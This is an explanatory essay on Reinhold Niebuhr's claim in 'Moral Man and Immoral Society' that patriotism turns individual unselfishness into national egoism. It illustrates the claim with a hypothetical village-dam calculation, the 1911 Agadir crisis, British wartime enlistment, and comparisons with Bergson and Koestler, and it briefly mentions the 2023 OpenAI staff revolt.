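# How Loyalty Turns Individual Unselfishness into Group Egoism

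## What did Niebuhr claim about loyalty and selfishness?

In 1932 the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr described a paradox of patriotism. People who put their country before themselves are, by most standards, behaving well, but Niebuhr argued that their devotion gives the country the power to pursue its own interests at other people's expense, so their unselfishness helps make the nation selfish. He was writing about states and their wars, but the same question has since come up about companies, including the laboratories that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2023 most employees of OpenAI, one of these laboratories, told their board that they might leave unless it resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed.

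Niebuhr (1892–1971) grew up in Missouri and Illinois, the son of a German immigrant pastor, and studied at two small church schools and then at Yale. He became pastor of a Detroit parish in 1915 and stayed for thirteen years, then taught at Union Theological Seminary in New York until he retired in 1960. He was a preacher, journalist and political campaigner as much as a scholar, and he said he could not claim to be a theologian. Many people outside the churches read him. The diplomat George Kennan called him "the father of us all", and Martin Luther King Jr. named him as one of his two major intellectual influences.

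Niebuhr said Detroit had shaped his ideas more than anything he had read. Bob Patterson, in *The Making of a Christian Realist*, describes how Niebuhr's parish there grew from eighteen families to nearly eight hundred members while Detroit's population tripled and the car industry came to dominate the city. Niebuhr's great opponent was Henry Ford, who defended his policies as humanitarian and good for his workers. Niebuhr saw men turned into parts of an assembly line while Ford made large profits. So he had seen a powerful group describe its conduct as generous well before he wrote a theory about it.

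Niebuhr had also felt and preached patriotism himself, before his later writing on the subject. When the United States entered the First World War, he was the pastor of a German-speaking congregation, and many Americans suspected their German neighbours of divided allegiance. He wrote in national magazines that German Americans should be loyal to America.

### The thesis of *Moral Man and Immoral Society*

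Niebuhr's claim about patriotism is part of the broader thesis of his book *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932). In the introduction, he argues that groups treat other groups worse than their members treat their own families, neighbours and workmates. A group has less reason with which to check its impulses, less ability to grasp what others need, and less capacity for what he calls self-transcendence, which roughly means stepping outside oneself and looking back critically. The result is "more unrestrained egoism" than the members show in their personal lives. He meant this to cover races and economic classes as well as nations.

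In an everyday example of what Niebuhr meant, a farmer who would never move his fence onto his neighbour's land may cheerfully support a government that annexes a province. He knows his neighbour, has to face him, and can imagine being the one who loses land, but he knows the people of the province only from newspapers, if at all. Nobody in the government can feel ashamed on the whole country's behalf the way he would feel ashamed of moving the fence.

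Niebuhr was arguing against people who thought this gap would close by itself. According to Law & Liberty's *Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist*, the Progressives of his day assumed that virtue rises with knowledge, but Niebuhr, while not denying that it sometimes does, thought this far too weak a basis for peace between large groups. He also disagreed with the social gospel, a Protestant movement to reform society through Christian ethics. Patterson describes its adherents, along with utopian Marxists, as expecting society to improve through good will. Niebuhr had started out as a religious liberal himself, but by 1932 he thought that kindness between people does not produce justice between groups, which therefore takes political pressure, sometimes including force.

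The title makes all this sound starker than he intended, and he knew it. His introduction concedes that "Moral Man and Immoral Society" suggests the distinction "too unqualifiedly", though he thought it a fair indication of the argument. Both halves of the title need softening. On the individual's side, a reference article from the publisher EBSCO summarises his political thought as holding that people are capable of self-transcendence but have an even stronger desire for domination, which is hardly a portrait of moral man. On the side of society, Law & Liberty notes that nations need not be wholly immune to moral considerations. Those considerations just rarely win against what a nation takes to be its interest. (In later life Niebuhr moved the two halves closer together still.)

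Niebuhr's claim is a comparison, so a counterexample would be a group that regularly treats outsiders at least as well as its own members treat the people around them. One generous act by a nation, such as a large gift of famine relief, does not refute him, any more than one cruel act by a citizen does. Niebuhr did not look for such groups systematically. He argued from history and his own observations, and he wrote the book in a single summer. His thesis is best read as a strong generalisation from a well-informed observer, one that could hold for some kinds of group and fail for others.

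### The paradox of patriotism

Niebuhr made his claim about patriotism in the fourth chapter, "The Morality of Nations". He called the selfishness of nations proverbial and cited George Washington's view that no one should trust a nation beyond its own interest. He added an account of where this selfishness gets its strength, writing that patriotism "transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism."

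"Transmutes" is an alchemist's word for turning one substance into another, and Niebuhr seems to have meant it in that sense. In the next sentence he calls loyalty to the nation "a high form of altruism" when compared with narrower loyalties. He says this without irony, and he is not accusing patriots of secret greed. Someone who gives up an evening, a salary or a life for millions of strangers has looked further beyond himself than someone who only looks after his relatives. Niebuhr accepts this, but says that the trouble starts with this unselfishness.

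A soldier who volunteers and dies gains nothing, and to his family and comrades his act looks purely unselfish. To the people of a village that his army has just burned, the same act looks like part of the force that burned it. Both descriptions are accurate, and the paradox involves no contradiction, because one is about the soldier and the other is about the nation. The paradox is uncomfortable because it comes with a causal claim, that the nation could not have done what it did, or not so freely, without people like him. How individual unselfishness becomes group egoism is a separate question, which involves the effect of devotion on a person's willingness to criticise.

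The argument is easy to muddle unless its main words stay fixed, so here is how to take them.

*Unselfishness* means giving up one's own advantage for the sake of others, whether or not they deserve it. A nurse who works unpaid nights is unselfish, and so is a gang member who goes to prison to protect his friends. If the word covered only sacrifices for good ends, Niebuhr's claim would be false by definition, because unselfishness could never contribute to anything bad.

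*Group egoism*, which Niebuhr also calls collective or national egoism, is a group's pursuit of its own power, survival or gain with little regard for outsiders. The term describes what the group does, so a group can be egoistic even though hardly anyone in it feels selfish. The paradox depends on this possibility. The term does not cover every group that looks after itself. For example, a country that guards its harvest while dealing fairly with its neighbours is pursuing its interest without disregarding anyone.

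*Loyalty* means a lasting attachment to a group, person or cause that leads someone to bear costs for it. Patriotism is loyalty to a nation. Loyalty and unselfishness often occur together, but not always. A passer-by who pulls a drowning stranger out of a river is unselfish without being loyal to anyone. A man may stick by his party through lean years partly because he enjoys its victories as though they were his own, and then it is not obvious how much he has given up. An old objection to Niebuhr's sentence is that the loyal member may not really be unselfish, and Niebuhr anticipated it.

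### Two claims that sound similar

Niebuhr's patriot can contribute to group egoism while sitting calmly alone at a desk, filling in a tax return or designing a better gun sight. He may be more disciplined and considerate than he would be if he cared only about himself. People who half remember Niebuhr's book often confuse this claim with the older idea that people behave worse in crowds, which the French writer Gustave Le Bon made famous in *The Crowd* (1895). Le Bon argued that a person in a crowd feels anonymous and powerful, catches the mood of those around him, and does things he would never do alone. That loss of self-control ends when the crowd goes home, whereas the patriot's behavior doesn't depend on a crowd, so better crowd policing would not change it.

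The other claim is that groups simply add up the selfishness of their members, so a nation is greedy because it contains many greedy people. This claim is harder to separate from Niebuhr's, because he believed a version of it himself. His introduction describes collective egoism as partly a compound of individuals' egoistic impulses, which have more effect when they join in a common impulse than when each person acts alone. He therefore thought that group selfishness had at least two sources, both at work at the same time. The paradox of patriotism concerns only the source that starts from a virtue.

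We can tell the two sources apart by asking what would happen if the members became less selfish. Suppose the citizens of a country give a tenth of their income to the common cause, and then, out of public spirit, start giving half. If national greed is just private greed added up, the country should become gentler. If Niebuhr is right about patriotism, its neighbours have more to worry about, because the country has five times as much money and its citizens are less inclined to ask what the money is for. The neighbours would benefit only if the citizens' public spirit extended to them too, or at least included some readiness to object to what their own country did.

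This is also why the sentence was such a strong argument against the reformers Niebuhr was addressing, who hoped to mend society by widening people's sympathies from the self to the family, the town and the country. Niebuhr answered that people had already succeeded in widening their sympathies as far as the nation, and that nations were the problem. He concluded that extending sympathy could not, by itself, solve the larger conflicts. One can object that sympathy for humanity as a whole would escape the paradox, since humanity has no outsiders to mistreat, or at least no human ones. That seems logically right, but there is no organisation of all humanity for people to serve, so anyone who wants to serve humanity has to do so through some smaller body, which does have outsiders.

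Readers soon applied the passage to the dictatorships. PEN America's *The Self-Deceptions of Empire* treats it as Niebuhr's answer to how the state under Hitler and Stalin got such a tight hold on people capable of thinking for themselves, and adds that he repeated the answer in later writings. He cannot have drawn it from Hitler's Germany, because the book came out before Hitler took office. The book's reputation rose during the 1930s because many people thought it had predicted fascism. I would be wary of treating those two regimes as proof, since both used terror and controlled the press. When refusing is dangerous, it is hard to tell how much of the obedience comes from devotion. A country whose citizens served even though they were free to refuse would be a better test.

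### Why Niebuhr began with nations

Niebuhr thought the relations between economic classes inside a country might well matter more for social justice than the relations between countries. He began with modern nations because he saw them as the clearest example of a human group, with the strongest cohesion, the least disputed central authority, and the most clearly defined membership. These features make it easier to compare what the members are like with what the group does.

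Niebuhr thought the nation's pre-eminence belonged to a particular period of history. He wrote that the church may have challenged the nation for people's loyalty in the Middle Ages, and that economic class might be doing so in his own day. This was a serious prospect in 1932, when socialist and communist parties were asking workers to put their class above their country. If class had won, he would have expected self-sacrificing workers to lend their strength to a class that pursued its own power. The paradox should therefore appear in any group that can hold that sort of devotion.

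Niebuhr's argument about nations may not apply to companies, and extending it to them needs separate evidence. Some of his conditions carry over well. A company's payroll makes its membership clear, and its board and chief executive usually make its authority clear. Companies resemble nations less in cohesion, because employees are paid, most can resign, and they also have obligations to their families, professions and countries. A company also cannot conscript anyone. However, people choose their employer far more often than their nation, and someone who chose an organisation for what it stands for may be more devoted to it than the average citizen is to the state he grew up in.

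After visiting a Detroit car factory, Niebuhr wrote in his diary that the men in the foundry could find no satisfaction in their work: "They simply work to make a living." The historian Ronald Stone doubts that Niebuhr ever talked to assembly-line workers and thinks he was projecting. If the diary is right, the car industry pursued its interests quite effectively with workers who came for the wages and felt little devotion to it. A company can evidently be selfish without relying on anyone's unselfishness, so finding a selfish company full of loyal employees is not enough to establish Niebuhr's paradox. One would also have to show that their loyalty contributed to the company's selfishness.

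## How does devotion to a group become the group's selfishness?

Niebuhr explained how devotion makes a nation selfish in a few sentences of his fourth chapter, so briefly that several separate claims can look like one. Here they are in order, with a reason he gave a little later for why people's devotion rarely extends to all of humanity.

1. Loyalty to the nation is altruistic compared with loyalty to a family, a town or a trade, because it takes in more people.
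2. It therefore attracts people's altruistic impulses. (Niebuhr says all of them.)
3. It can become so fervent that citizens almost completely lose their critical attitude towards the nation and its undertakings.
4. This unqualified devotion gives the nation its power, and also the freedom to use that power without moral restraint.
5. Humanity as a whole is "too vague to inspire devotion", so the altruistic impulse stops at the border.

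He concluded that "the unselfishness of individuals makes for the selfishness of nations."

Citizens' devotion does not by itself explain a nation's selfishness, because a government whose citizens let it do as it likes could use that freedom to be generous. Niebuhr would have answered with the broader thesis of his book. The ethicist David Little (1993), in *The Recovery of Liberalism*, reads him as saying that individuals have a natural sympathy for their own kind, and that nations find such sympathy difficult, if not impossible. So devoted citizens supply the means to pursue the nation's selfish aims and stop raising objections that might have got in the way, but their devotion is not the source of those aims.

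### A village and its dam

This example is not Niebuhr's, and its numbers are hypothetical. A village of 100 people is building a dam. A villager who works on it for a day loses 5 units in effort and time. That day's work gives each of the other 99 villagers 0.1 units in better harvests, or 9.9 in all. It also takes water from the people downstream, who lose 20.

Whether a villager turns up for work depends on whose gains and losses he counts as equal to his own.

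| Whom the villager counts | Sum for one day's work | Does he work? |
|---|---|---|
| Only himself | −5 | No |
| Himself and 20 relatives and friends | 2 − 5 = −3 | No |
| The whole village | 9.9 − 5 = +4.9 | Yes |
| Everyone, including the people downstream | 9.9 − 5 − 20 = −15.1 | No |
| Everyone, but he believes the harm downstream is only 2 | 9.9 − 5 − 2 = +2.9 | Yes |

If all 100 villagers do a day's work, the village gains 490 and the people downstream lose 2,000. Each villager has given up 5 and received 9.9 from the others' work, a net gain of 4.9, although none of them worked for that reason. A village of egoists would not have built the dam, because each of them would have hoped to enjoy the water while the others did the digging. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It is usually considered bad for the group, but here it would have protected the people downstream.

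A villager who cares only about his relatives and friends is also no threat to the people downstream, because the work would seem worthwhile to him only if he cared about more than 50 others as much as himself. Once his sympathy extends somewhere past half the village, he becomes a threat, and he remains one until he cares about the people downstream too. This is the difficulty for the reformers who wanted to widen people's sympathies.

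The last row of the table shows the effect of lost criticism alone. This villager has no bias towards his own village, but he has stopped asking awkward questions about the dam, or never heard the answers. So he does exactly what the village patriot does, and the people downstream lose 20 in both cases.

In practice the two faults would probably occur together. Suppose a villager counts a loss downstream as half as important as a loss in the village. If he knows the true harm is 20, he counts it as 10 and stays at home. If he thinks it is 8, he counts it as 4, which is less than the 4.9 that he and his village gain together, and he goes to work. Even a villager who knows the full harm will work if he values outsiders at less than about a quarter of his fellow villagers, and many people who consider themselves decent neighbours would discount outsiders that much without noticing.

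The sums leave out whether the outsiders have any right to what they lose. Niebuhr admired Gandhi's campaign against British rule but, according to the essay from PEN America, pointed out that Gandhi's boycott of British cotton left children in Manchester undernourished. Like the dam-builders, Indians who gave up imported cloth were making a sacrifice for their own people that hurt outsiders. But they had a just complaint against the empire that profited from the cloth. Harm to outsiders is therefore not enough to show group egoism. One also has to ask what the group was entitled to and whether its members gave the harm any weight.

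### Why the impulse stops at the border

Three of Niebuhr's steps are psychological claims that evidence could refute: that the nation attracts people's altruism, that fervour stops them from criticising it, and that humanity is too vague to inspire devotion. His opening claim, that patriotism is altruistic compared with narrower loyalties, depends mostly on what we call altruism. It is true in that a nation contains more people than a family, but doubtful if altruism also depends on how much someone gives up. A woman who leaves her job to nurse her father gives up far more than a man who salutes the flag and complains less than his neighbours about taxes. Niebuhr himself thought that some of the patriot's devotion was vicarious selfishness, meaning that the patriot enjoys his nation's power as if it were his own.

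Niebuhr clearly overstated the claim that loyalty to the nation draws in *all* altruistic impulses. In the early 1790s, many British families stopped buying sugar grown by slaves in the West Indies. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people took part. They gave up something they liked for the sake of people overseas whom they would never meet, against the interests of British planters and merchants.

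A more cautious version of Niebuhr's claim is that the nation draws more altruism than any other large group, and draws some of it away from other causes. If people have a limited stock of generosity and patriotism uses it up, gifts to foreign causes should fall when national feeling is strong. They should also be lower among devoted patriots than among equally generous people who are less attached to their country. If patriots give more to foreigners as well, then altruism is not a fixed stock. Patriotism could still make a nation more selfish in that case, but Niebuhr would be wrong that the nation absorbs people's generosity.

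Niebuhr says that loyalty to the nation attracts altruistic impulses because it is broader than other loyalties. Humanity is broader still, so it should attract even more of them, but he says it attracts very few. Breadth therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and his argument also depends on how vividly people can picture the group.

Symbols matter to Niebuhr because he thought people become aware of any large group only through things that stand for it. A nation's symbols include its government, state ceremonies, soldiers on parade, and in some countries a royal family. Niebuhr also included the landscape in which a person grew up. People attach their childhood memories to the country as a whole and come to feel grateful to it for hills and rivers that no government made. On this account, the nation wins people's loyalty because it is the largest group they can easily imagine, since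 humanity as a whole has no comparable symbols.

If that is the reason, the border is less fixed than it looks, because people can invent symbols. The Red Cross has had an emblem since the 1860s, and many people have worked under it to help wounded people they never met. But it is a mixed counterexample, because the movement works through national societies, which devoted much of their effort in the two world wars to their own countries' soldiers. Niebuhr's claim seems right if it means that people find it harder to devote themselves to humanity than to a nation, which is all he needs. Psychologists and economists have since studied in the laboratory whether people will pay to help their own group even when outsiders suffer for it.

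### Crisis and the loss of criticism

Niebuhr thought that in normal times the ordinary citizen feels only a faint attachment to the nation, because it is too big to make much impression on him. It becomes real to him when it is in conflict with another nation. Devotion and the reluctance to criticise therefore both peak in a crisis, above all in war. This is bad for outsiders, because that is when the government is about to use its power on them. Niebuhr also noted that a nation's leaders can nearly always describe an attack as a defence.

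The government faces a difficulty here too, because citizens want to feel both that the nation is their own special community and that it stands for something good for everybody. In war it is hard to believe both. Niebuhr observed that nations refuse to go to war unless the national interest is in danger, and then continue the war only by proving that "something much more than national interest is at stake." This would be like the village asking for volunteers because the fields need water and then, once the digging has become exhausting, announcing that the dam will benefit the entire valley. That announcement would matter most to the villager who counts everyone equally, because he would not work without it.

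Niebuhr gave a further reason why criticism disappears. He thought that people in any society nearly always take criticism as a sign of disloyalty, because critics and traitors both disturb its unity and are hard to tell apart. This makes it risky to speak up, even for someone who has kept their own judgement. Silence is therefore poor evidence of what people think, because a country whose doubters are frightened looks much the same from outside as one where everyone has been carried away.

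There is fairly good evidence that crises reduce criticism. In Gallup's polls, 51 per cent of Americans approved of President George W. Bush just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 90 per cent did two weeks later. But fervour may not fully explain such jumps. The political scientist Richard Brody argued that they depend a good deal on opposition politicians, who hold back at first and leave journalists with little except support to report. If he is right, some citizens stop criticising because they hear little criticism.

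People can also resent criticism without any crisis. *Honest Patriotism*, a 2007 article in the Jesuit magazine *America*, says Alexis de Tocqueville complained in the 1830s that Americans resented all foreign criticism. He called this "irritable patriotism", and the article connects it with insecurity about being a new nation. Niebuhr had a different cause in mind. Tocqueville's complaint also concerns only criticism from foreigners. Americans were fiercely criticising one another's politics in that decade, so resenting outsiders' criticism does not prove that citizens have lost their judgement.

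Niebuhr hedged this step more than the others. He wrote that the critical attitude is "almost" destroyed, and only "on occasion", which makes the claim more plausible but harder to refute. A fair test would be whether, during a crisis, the most devoted citizens know less than others about the harm their country is doing, or object to it less when they know as much. If they were just as well informed and just as ready to object, that would be evidence against the claim.

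### Agadir, 1911

Niebuhr's own example is a crisis that did not end in war. In July 1911 Germany sent a gunboat, the *Panther*, to the port of Agadir to protest against growing French influence in Morocco. Britain was not a party to the quarrel, which the Germans regarded as a matter between themselves and France. But David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), warned Germany off in a speech at the Mansion House in London. In *Mansion House Speech*, Lloyd George (1911) said that if Britain could keep the peace only by giving up its "great and beneficent position" and letting others treat it as of no account, then "peace at that price would be a humiliation intolerable for a great country".

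Niebuhr regarded the affair as a quarrel among robbers over African territory. He was struck that a minister could offer his citizens' lives for national honour and expect them to agree. He thought most patriots would support any national ambition, however petty.

Niebuhr quoted the speech accurately but left out what came just before. Lloyd George had said that he would make great sacrifices to preserve peace, and that only questions "of the greatest national moment" could justify disturbing it. Those lines make him sound less reckless, but they do little to weaken Niebuhr's point, because the question at stake was Britain's standing among the powers, and nobody had attacked Britain. Lloyd George also called Britain's position "beneficent." A listener who believed that it was good for everyone had no reason to weigh foreigners' interests against it. Like the villager who thinks the dam does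 little harm, he could support the policy without being selfish.

According to *This Day In History*, the speech made clear to Germany that France was not isolated, and Kaiser Wilhelm, who had been reluctant from the start, told his foreign office to back down. In November Germany recognised France's position in Morocco and received part of the French Congo in return. Neither government consulted the people who lived in those places. One could defend the speech because it may have helped to prevent a war, but it did nothing for the Moroccans.

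National honour also influenced Germany's response. The Spectator (1911) reported on 11 November that the German Chancellor had complained bitterly about the speech. He said the French and British newspapers had read it as a chauvinistic attack on Germany, and nobody in Britain had objected to that reading. This is evidence for Niebuhr's claim that criticism disappears in a crisis, but the Chancellor was an offended party. The Spectator's report a fortnight later is more revealing. Germany had no designs on Moroccan territory, but after the speech its government would not let Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, tell the House of Commons so, because it might look as though Lloyd George had extracted the assurance.

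So a fact that might have calmed the British public stayed secret in order to protect German pride. This suggests an explanation for the loss of criticism that differs from Niebuhr's. However calm they were, the British could not weigh their government's policy properly that summer, because ministers and diplomats kept the relevant information to themselves. Grey did not give the Commons an account of his conversations with the German ambassador until late November, in *Sir Edward Grey's Statement*. He said that what had passed had made it impossible to postpone a full statement any longer, and that "we must have some regard to our own public opinion".

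A Foreign Secretary who has to explain himself to the public cannot act entirely as he likes. That winter Arthur Ponsonby, Noel Buxton and other Liberal members of Parliament organised to press Grey for better relations with Germany and more parliamentary control over foreign policy. Lloyd George had once been a similar critic. He opposed the Boer War, and when he tried to speak against it in Birmingham in 1901, a crowd stormed the hall and he escaped dressed as a policeman. The crowd behaved much as Niebuhr would have expected, but Lloyd George kept his seat in Parliament and was in the cabinet four years later. Agadir therefore illustrates well how a minister could appeal to patriotism, but it is weaker evidence that patriotism had become unqualified.

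### Does a selfish nation need unselfish citizens?

The crisis ended before the British had to show what they would give, but three years later they did. Britain had no conscription when the First World War began, and about two and a half million men volunteered for its army by the end of 1915. Unlike the subjects of Hitler and Stalin, they were free to refuse. Their enlistment strongly supports Niebuhr's claim that devotion gives a nation power, though not everyone enlisted out of devotion. Some were out of work, some went because their friends were going, and some feared being shamed by the women who handed white feathers to men in civilian clothes. Historians disagree about whether Britain was using that power selfishly.

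In January 1916 Parliament introduced conscription because there were no longer enough volunteers, and the army kept growing. This complicates Niebuhr's claim that unqualified devotion is "the very basis of the nation's power", because compulsion can evidently supply some of that power too.

The village example shows why. An egoist will not dig voluntarily, but he might well vote for a law that makes everybody dig, since he would give up 5 and get back 9.9. The village could then build its dam without any unselfish members, as long as a constable cost less than 4.9 a head. If the villagers are devoted, it doesn't need the constable. On this view, devotion is one source of a group's power, and it saves the expense of enforcement. It matters most where compulsion is expensive or impossible, as in a voluntary association whose members can leave. Even a state that relies on compulsion needs many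 people who obey willingly, because it can't assign a constable to watch everyone, including the other constables.

In his PEN America essay, David Bromwich calls the harm done by devotion unnecessary. Every society must accept some regulation, coercion and punishment, but people who hand over their generous instincts to a collective add an evil beyond that minimum. He reads Niebuhr's passage as a lament, disagreeing with those who take it for a melancholy defence of selfish nations.

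A group's freedom to use power without moral restraint depends much more on whether its members' devotion is "unqualified" than on how much they sacrifice. Leaders whose followers would give a great deal but might stop still have to be careful. A smaller following that would support them whatever they did would leave them freer. To test Niebuhr's whole claim, a study would therefore have to measure how much members sacrifice and find out under what conditions they would stop.

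### If one of the steps is wrong

If fervour does not destroy criticism, and citizens see clearly what their country is doing, the conclusion still holds in a weaker form. Villagers who know that the dam costs the people downstream 20 a day will still build it if they give outsiders' interests little enough weight. But leaders lose some of their freedom, because those who object can speak, organise and perhaps win over others.

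If instead people can devote themselves to humanity as fully as to a nation, the conclusion holds only when they are misinformed. Nobody who counted everyone equally would help with the dam unless he believed the harm was less than 4.9. A selfish government could still use such people, but only by deceiving them or letting them deceive themselves. If citizens care about outsiders and know what is happening to them, their unselfishness works against the nation's selfishness and the paradox disappears.

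Niebuhr's broader thesis could hold even if this explanation fails. Little quotes Niebuhr's preface to the 1960 edition, in which he said that contemporary experience "validates rather than refutes the basic thesis of this volume". In 1965 Niebuhr described that thesis as the claim that the self-regard of a class, race or nation is more stubborn than the egoism of individuals. This could be true even of groups whose members feel no devotion to them.

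It matters in practice whether ignorance or narrow sympathy contributes more to the group's selfishness. If citizens support a harmful policy because they don't know what it does to outsiders, a free press, a parliamentary inquiry or one honest official might change their minds. Narrow sympathy is harder to overcome, because citizens could read the inquiry's full report and still vote for the policy again.

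## Is the loyal member really unselfish?

The villager who worked on the dam gave up 5 units for the sake of his neighbours' harvests. Suppose he was also proud of belonging to a village that could build a dam, and the pride was worth 3 units to him. Then his net sacrifice was only 2. If the pride was worth 6, he came out ahead, though the people downstream would have lost just as much. Niebuhr's paradox depends on the member's sacrifice being real. If it isn't, the nation's selfishness comes from its members' private selfishness, acted out on a larger scale.

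### Pleasure in the nation's power

Niebuhr raised this doubt himself, in the same chapter as the paradox. Patriotic altruism, he wrote, contains "an alloy of projected self-interest". In his account, the ordinary citizen wants power and prestige but gets little of either, because his abilities are limited and other people stand in his way. So he identifies himself with the nation and satisfies his selfishness vicariously. A clerk who would never push a colleague aside can be delighted when his country's navy overtakes a rival's. Niebuhr therefore called the nation both "a check upon, and a final vent for" individual egoism.

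The clerk's reward doesn't have to be money. Niebuhr quoted the poet Wilfrid Scawen Blunt, who thought his friend Winston Churchill cared about the British Empire more out of vanity than for the profits of trade.

Niebuhr thought that unselfishness and vicarious selfishness together gave national egoism its great force, and he didn't conclude that the altruism was fake. The village shows how the two could combine. A villager who values his neighbours' gains at three-tenths of his own counts the 9.9 units his work brings them as about 3. He gives up 5 units by working, so neither this concern for his neighbours nor pride worth 2.5 would be enough on its own to make him work. Together they are worth 5.5, so he works. Pride makes up for half of what he gives up, and he gives up the other half for his neighbours.

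A person who enjoys serving his country is not necessarily doing it for the enjoyment. The English clergyman Joseph Butler argued in his sermons of 1726 that people can get pleasure from a thing only if they already want it. A mother is overjoyed when her child recovers because she cares about the child, and it would be odd to call her selfish for it. In the same way, a patriot's pleasure in his country's success may show only that he cares about the people who live there.

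What pleases the loyal member is a better guide to his motives. If he is thrilled when his country wins a war but bored when it halves infant deaths, he probably wants prestige. If the fall in infant deaths pleases him at least as much, Niebuhr's suspicion that he is selfish is harder to defend.

A study of American football fans gives some support to the idea that frustrated people lean on their group. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues reported that they had telephoned university students, given them a short quiz, and told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. The caller then asked about one of the university team's games. Among students told they had done badly, 40 per cent said "we" when describing a win, but only 14 per cent when the team hadn't won. Among those told they had done well, the figures were 24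 and 22 per cent. But saying "we" requires no sacrifice, unlike the loyalty of Niebuhr's patriots.

The British volunteers of 1914 sacrificed a great deal. If most had wanted a share in national glory, enlistment would probably have dropped when the army was losing. On 30 August *The Times* described broken British regiments retreating through France. Four days later 33,204 men enlisted, more than on any other day of the voluntary campaign. Some may have feared an invasion, and others probably expected victory in the end, but the hope of sharing in a triumph does not look like the main reason they joined that week.

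### Niebuhr's changing view of the individual

H. Richard Niebuhr, Reinhold's younger brother and a theologian at Yale, thought *Moral Man and Immoral Society* was too generous about how people behave in their private lives. The brothers also disagreed publicly in 1932 about how Christians should respond to Japan's invasion of Manchuria, when Richard defended "the grace of doing nothing" (Gaston, 2014, *A Bad Kind of Magic*).

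In a letter about the book, Richard told Reinhold that he was still too romantic about individuals and their face-to-face relationships, where there was as much hypocrisy as in the behaviour of groups. His example was his love for Reinhold, his brother, which involved vicarious selfishness. When he looked at it closely, he found pride, because he took some of the credit for what Reinhold did, as well as ambition and jealousy.

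If Richard was right, Reinhold could no longer contrast pure personal relationships with impure national ones. But his objection does not refute Reinhold's claim that individuals treat each other better than nations do, which may hold even if their motives are equally mixed. A jealous brother can be as vain as any patriot, but like the farmer who would never move his fence, he has to face the person he hurts.

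Reinhold had been suspicious of his own motives before this. According to McKeogh's *Reinhold Niebuhr's Christian Realism/Christian Idealism*, Reinhold wondered as a pacifist in the 1920s whether he would be so devoted to peace if he belonged to a nation less content with what it had. He suspected that much American pacifism made a selfish national position look ethical. His worry shows how hard it is to sort out motives by looking inward, since a pacifist may feel that he is rising above his nation's interests while he is serving them.

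By 1941, when he published the first volume of *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, Niebuhr had found a deeper source of vicarious selfishness than thwarted ambition. According to McKeogh, Niebuhr thought that all people are anxious because they are free enough to see beyond their situation but are still limited. They sin when they refuse to accept their insecurity and try to escape it at other people's expense, often through pride.

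An anxious person can find an escape in his nation, because it is larger than he is and will probably outlive him. Niebuhr wrote that collective egotism lets the individual "lose himself in a larger whole", but also lets him glorify himself in ways that would be ridiculous if he were alone. People laugh at a man who claims to be the greatest person alive, but they may cheer if he says the same about their country. Niebuhr quoted the philosopher Philip Leon, who said that individuals together set up a god, which each of them then quietly identifies with himself. On this view, the patriot loses himself and enlarges himself in a single act, so it makes little sense to ask which is his real motive.

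The loyal member can even be devoted to a principle that sounds universal. According to Gaston, Niebuhr complained in 1947 that American graduation speeches gave the impression that the country had only one religion, "devotion to democracy". An American who praises democracy is praising something that belongs to everyone, but he is also praising himself if he believes that his country is its chief representative.

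In his 1941 account, Niebuhr held that everyone feels this temptation. He allowed that it might be especially strong in people who felt inferior, and mentioned the insecure lower middle classes who supported fascism, but he thought they felt only a more extreme form of it than other people. The football study fits his earlier explanation better, because students who believed they had done well hardly relied on the team. But the study is a small piece of evidence, and a quiz cannot show whether everyone is anxious about being mortal.

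In 1965 Niebuhr published *Man's Nature and His Communities*, which Time's *Theology Taking Inventory* called "partly a confession of past errors". In it he reported a young friend's suggestion that a better title for his 1932 book would have been "The Not So Moral Man in His Less Moral Communities". He later told Patrick Granfield, in an interview for *Commonweal*, that the new book revised everything he had previously said on the subject, and that Augustine would have called the revisions recantations. But he regretted his polemical tone more than his positions.

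In the joke title, the individual is no longer moral, but communities are still less moral than he is. Niebuhr's view also changed less than the two titles suggest. In Modern Age's reading, he already believed around the time of the 1932 book that individuals could barely rise above self-interest and that groups could not do so at all.

He also did not conclude that everyone is simply selfish. In the 1965 book he argued that people who seek only their own good defeat themselves, while those who give themselves to others tend to become more fully themselves. He thought that the ability to give depends on first receiving security from others, usually in the family. So a sacrifice could benefit the person who made it without being made for the sake of that benefit.

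### Bergson and Koestler on genuine devotion

Two other writers on the same problem thought much less about the patriot's hidden rewards. One was the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who published *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* in 1932, the same year as Niebuhr's book. He distinguished a closed morality, which holds a society together and readies it to defend itself against others, from an open morality, which takes in all of humanity. Closed morality works through pressure and habit, so people mostly do their duty without deliberating. Open morality works by attracting people to a saint or hero whose example makes them want to live differently.

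Bergson's account of the closed society doesn't require its members to be secretly ambitious. He thought we love the people we live with partly as allies against everybody else, so affection within the group and hostility towards outsiders have the same origin. He also described modern patriotism as a noble feeling that involves no calculation and draws on the best in people. He knew the feeling well, having told a French academy in August 1914 that the fight against Germany was the fight of civilisation against barbarism.

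Bergson agreed with Niebuhr that widening people's sympathy from the family to the nation will never extend it to humanity. Niebuhr thought this was because humanity is too vague an idea. Bergson thought there was a more basic difference, because loving a nation means loving a group that excludes someone, and loving humanity does not. If he is right, better symbols for humanity would not be enough unless people also stopped uniting against outsiders. However, many people are loyal to their country and also help foreigners, so the two moralities are evidently less separate in practice than in his book.

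Arthur Koestler, a Hungarian-born novelist who had spent most of the 1930s in the Communist Party, made the strongest case for genuine devotion. In *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) he argued that every person has a tendency to assert himself and a "self-transcending" tendency to belong to something larger. He blamed human violence on the second, though most moralists blame the first, and argued that the altruism of a group's members sustains the egotism of the group. He thought that murders for private gain were insignificant in history compared with the killing that people did out of devotion to a flag, a leader or a faith, often at the risk of their own lives.

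Koestler's account is very nearly Niebuhr's paradox without the self-interest that Niebuhr found mixed into loyalty. Koestler's fanatic gives up both his private ambition and his separate judgement, so he is unselfish in two senses, generous towards his comrades and no longer much of an independent self. Such a person would not seek prestige, and frustrating his personal ambitions would not make him any more dangerous.

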